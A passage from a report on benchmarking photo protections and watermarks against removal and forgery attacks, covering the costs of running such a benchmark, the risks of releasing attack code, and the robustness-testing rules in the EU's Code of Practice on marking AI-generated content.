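| Fixed suite, worst result | 16% (11–21%) | 71% (67–75%) |
| Outside attack, worst result | 6% (1–11%) | 22% (18–26%) |
| Effort behind the outside attack | Three teams; 310 processor-hours, then 40 seconds per photo | Three teams; 120 processor-hours, then 5 seconds per photo |
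| Forgery | Not applicable | 41 of 500 attempts succeed (6–11%) |
| False positives | Not applicable | 94 of 100,000 photos (0.08–0.12%) |
| Each signal alone | 58% on the worst hidden target, no attack | 78% after the fixed suite |
| Next test | March 2027, with the stored files and the newest version | Same |

The 16% comes from three measurements. After the strongest purifier in the suite, unprotected photos gave a face match of 0.57 and protected ones gave 0.49, while two strangers typically match at 0.08. The remaining effect is therefore

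$$\frac{0.57-0.49}{0.57-0.08} \approx 16\%.$$

For someone deciding whether to post a photo, the 50%, which describes careless misuse with an unfamiliar model, and the 6%, which describes a determined attacker, are more useful than the 80%, though an advertisement could accurately quote the 80% from this record. Adding the watermark also lowers the perturbation's score from 58% to 50%, and adding the perturbation lowers the watermark's detection rate from 78% to 71%. Because forgeries succeed 8% of the time, the watermark would be poor evidence on its own in an ownership dispute.

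### Difficulties in running the benchmark

Developers who can submit many versions may fit their tool to the benchmark. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will be almost four points too high on average. At the watermark contest's rate of five submissions a day, a team could try 20 versions in four days. Organisers can reduce this problem by limiting submissions and scoring the final version on images and models that they didn't use in earlier rounds.

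Other researchers can't check a removal attack without its code, and developers need the details to improve the next version. But releasing the code would put photos already online at greater risk. The organisers could publish the scores immediately, share the code with developers and vetted researchers, and decide later whether to release it publicly. Delaying release would do little to prevent attacks that use ordinary image editors, which anyone can already get.

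Closed software limits what outsiders can measure. The public version of Glaze, for example, has only three strength settings, so nobody could adjust it until viewers were right exactly 60% of the time. The organisers could ask the developer to protect the test pictures at the required strength, or test the available settings and report how visible each one is. A company can also change the model behind a commercial editor without changing the model's name. Rerunning a few unprotected photos each time would help reveal such changes.

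A benchmark for style protection needs work by artists whose styles the models haven't already learned. These artists may have the most to lose from a successful imitation, so they could be as reluctant to take part as the artists Hönig and colleagues approached. The organisers could pay artists, agree with them on what may be generated and let them withdraw their pictures later. But each withdrawal would make new results harder to compare with old ones, and the artists who volunteer may not be typical.

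Running this benchmark would also take a lot of computing time. With 200 people, five models, ten attacks and one condition without an attack, each protection needs 11,000 fine-tuning runs. At 15 minutes each, that takes 2,750 processor-hours. Unprotected photos need another 11,000 runs, but every protection can share them, so comparing eight protections would take about 24,750 processor-hours. The organisers could save more than half of the runs for each protection by trying all ten attacks on 20 people and then using only the strongest three on the other 180, but they might drop an attack that works well only on certain faces.

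### What the EU code asks of robustness tests

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their outputs so that software can detect them. The marks must be robust as far as is technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can meet this requirement. It covers images, audio, video and text from AI systems, but not the perturbations that people add to their own photos.

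The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content is voluntary, but the legal duties are binding. The European Commission (2026) announced the final text on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, a body of EU member states, did so on 9 July. The Commission has since confirmed both findings. The duties began to apply on 2 August, and Hodge (2026) reported on them that month in *New transparency rules come into force for AI-generated content*. In June, Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that a proposed amendment could give providers already on the market until 2 December, so a provider with an older system should check which date applies.

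According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign must show the authorities in some other way that they comply. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities still make the final assessment, as Garina notes.

For most content that can spread online, signatories must use at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Their robustness tests have two parts. The first covers ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, mirroring and photographing a screen. In PREEMPT, cropping or mirroring made the messages in VINE and Robust-Wide watermarks unreadable, so either would struggle with this part if it were the only layer. But Bontcheva and colleagues judge the layers together, so a provider doesn't have to show that the watermark alone survives every test.

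The second part covers malicious behaviour such as removing, copying, regenerating or modifying marks. This includes forgery, meaning changes that misrepresent where the content came from. Providers must use the same measures for both parts, such as the detector's error rate. As far as possible, they must also measure accuracy on data they didn't use to develop the system, including content without their mark.

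These rules match several of the requirements above, but they leave the most important choices to the provider. The code sets no maximum error rate or common attack suite, and each provider decides which malicious behaviour is plausible enough to test. Providers can choose whether to have independent experts attack their marks. The code also encourages them to help build public benchmarks and reference datasets.

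Two other rules in the code could make outside testing easier. Signatories must give independent researchers free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. They may replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and can still read earlier marks, which would let researchers retest stored files. The public will usually get access to the detectors too, so attackers can learn from their results. The code therefore encourages limits on how quickly people can send requests.

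Signatories also promise not to market or promote tools whose purpose is to remove the markings. The promise presumably doesn't prevent testing, because the code encourages exercises in which experts attack the marks. But a company that wanted to publicly release a full removal suite would have to consider whether the promise covers it.

Under the code, a provider could rely on a single marking technique if it proved on a recognised benchmark that the technique performs at least as well as the required combination of techniques. The AI Office, which oversees the code, can endorse a benchmark after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories. Until a benchmark is recognised, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice. Two companies could therefore both report robust watermarks after testing different attacks at different false-positive rates.
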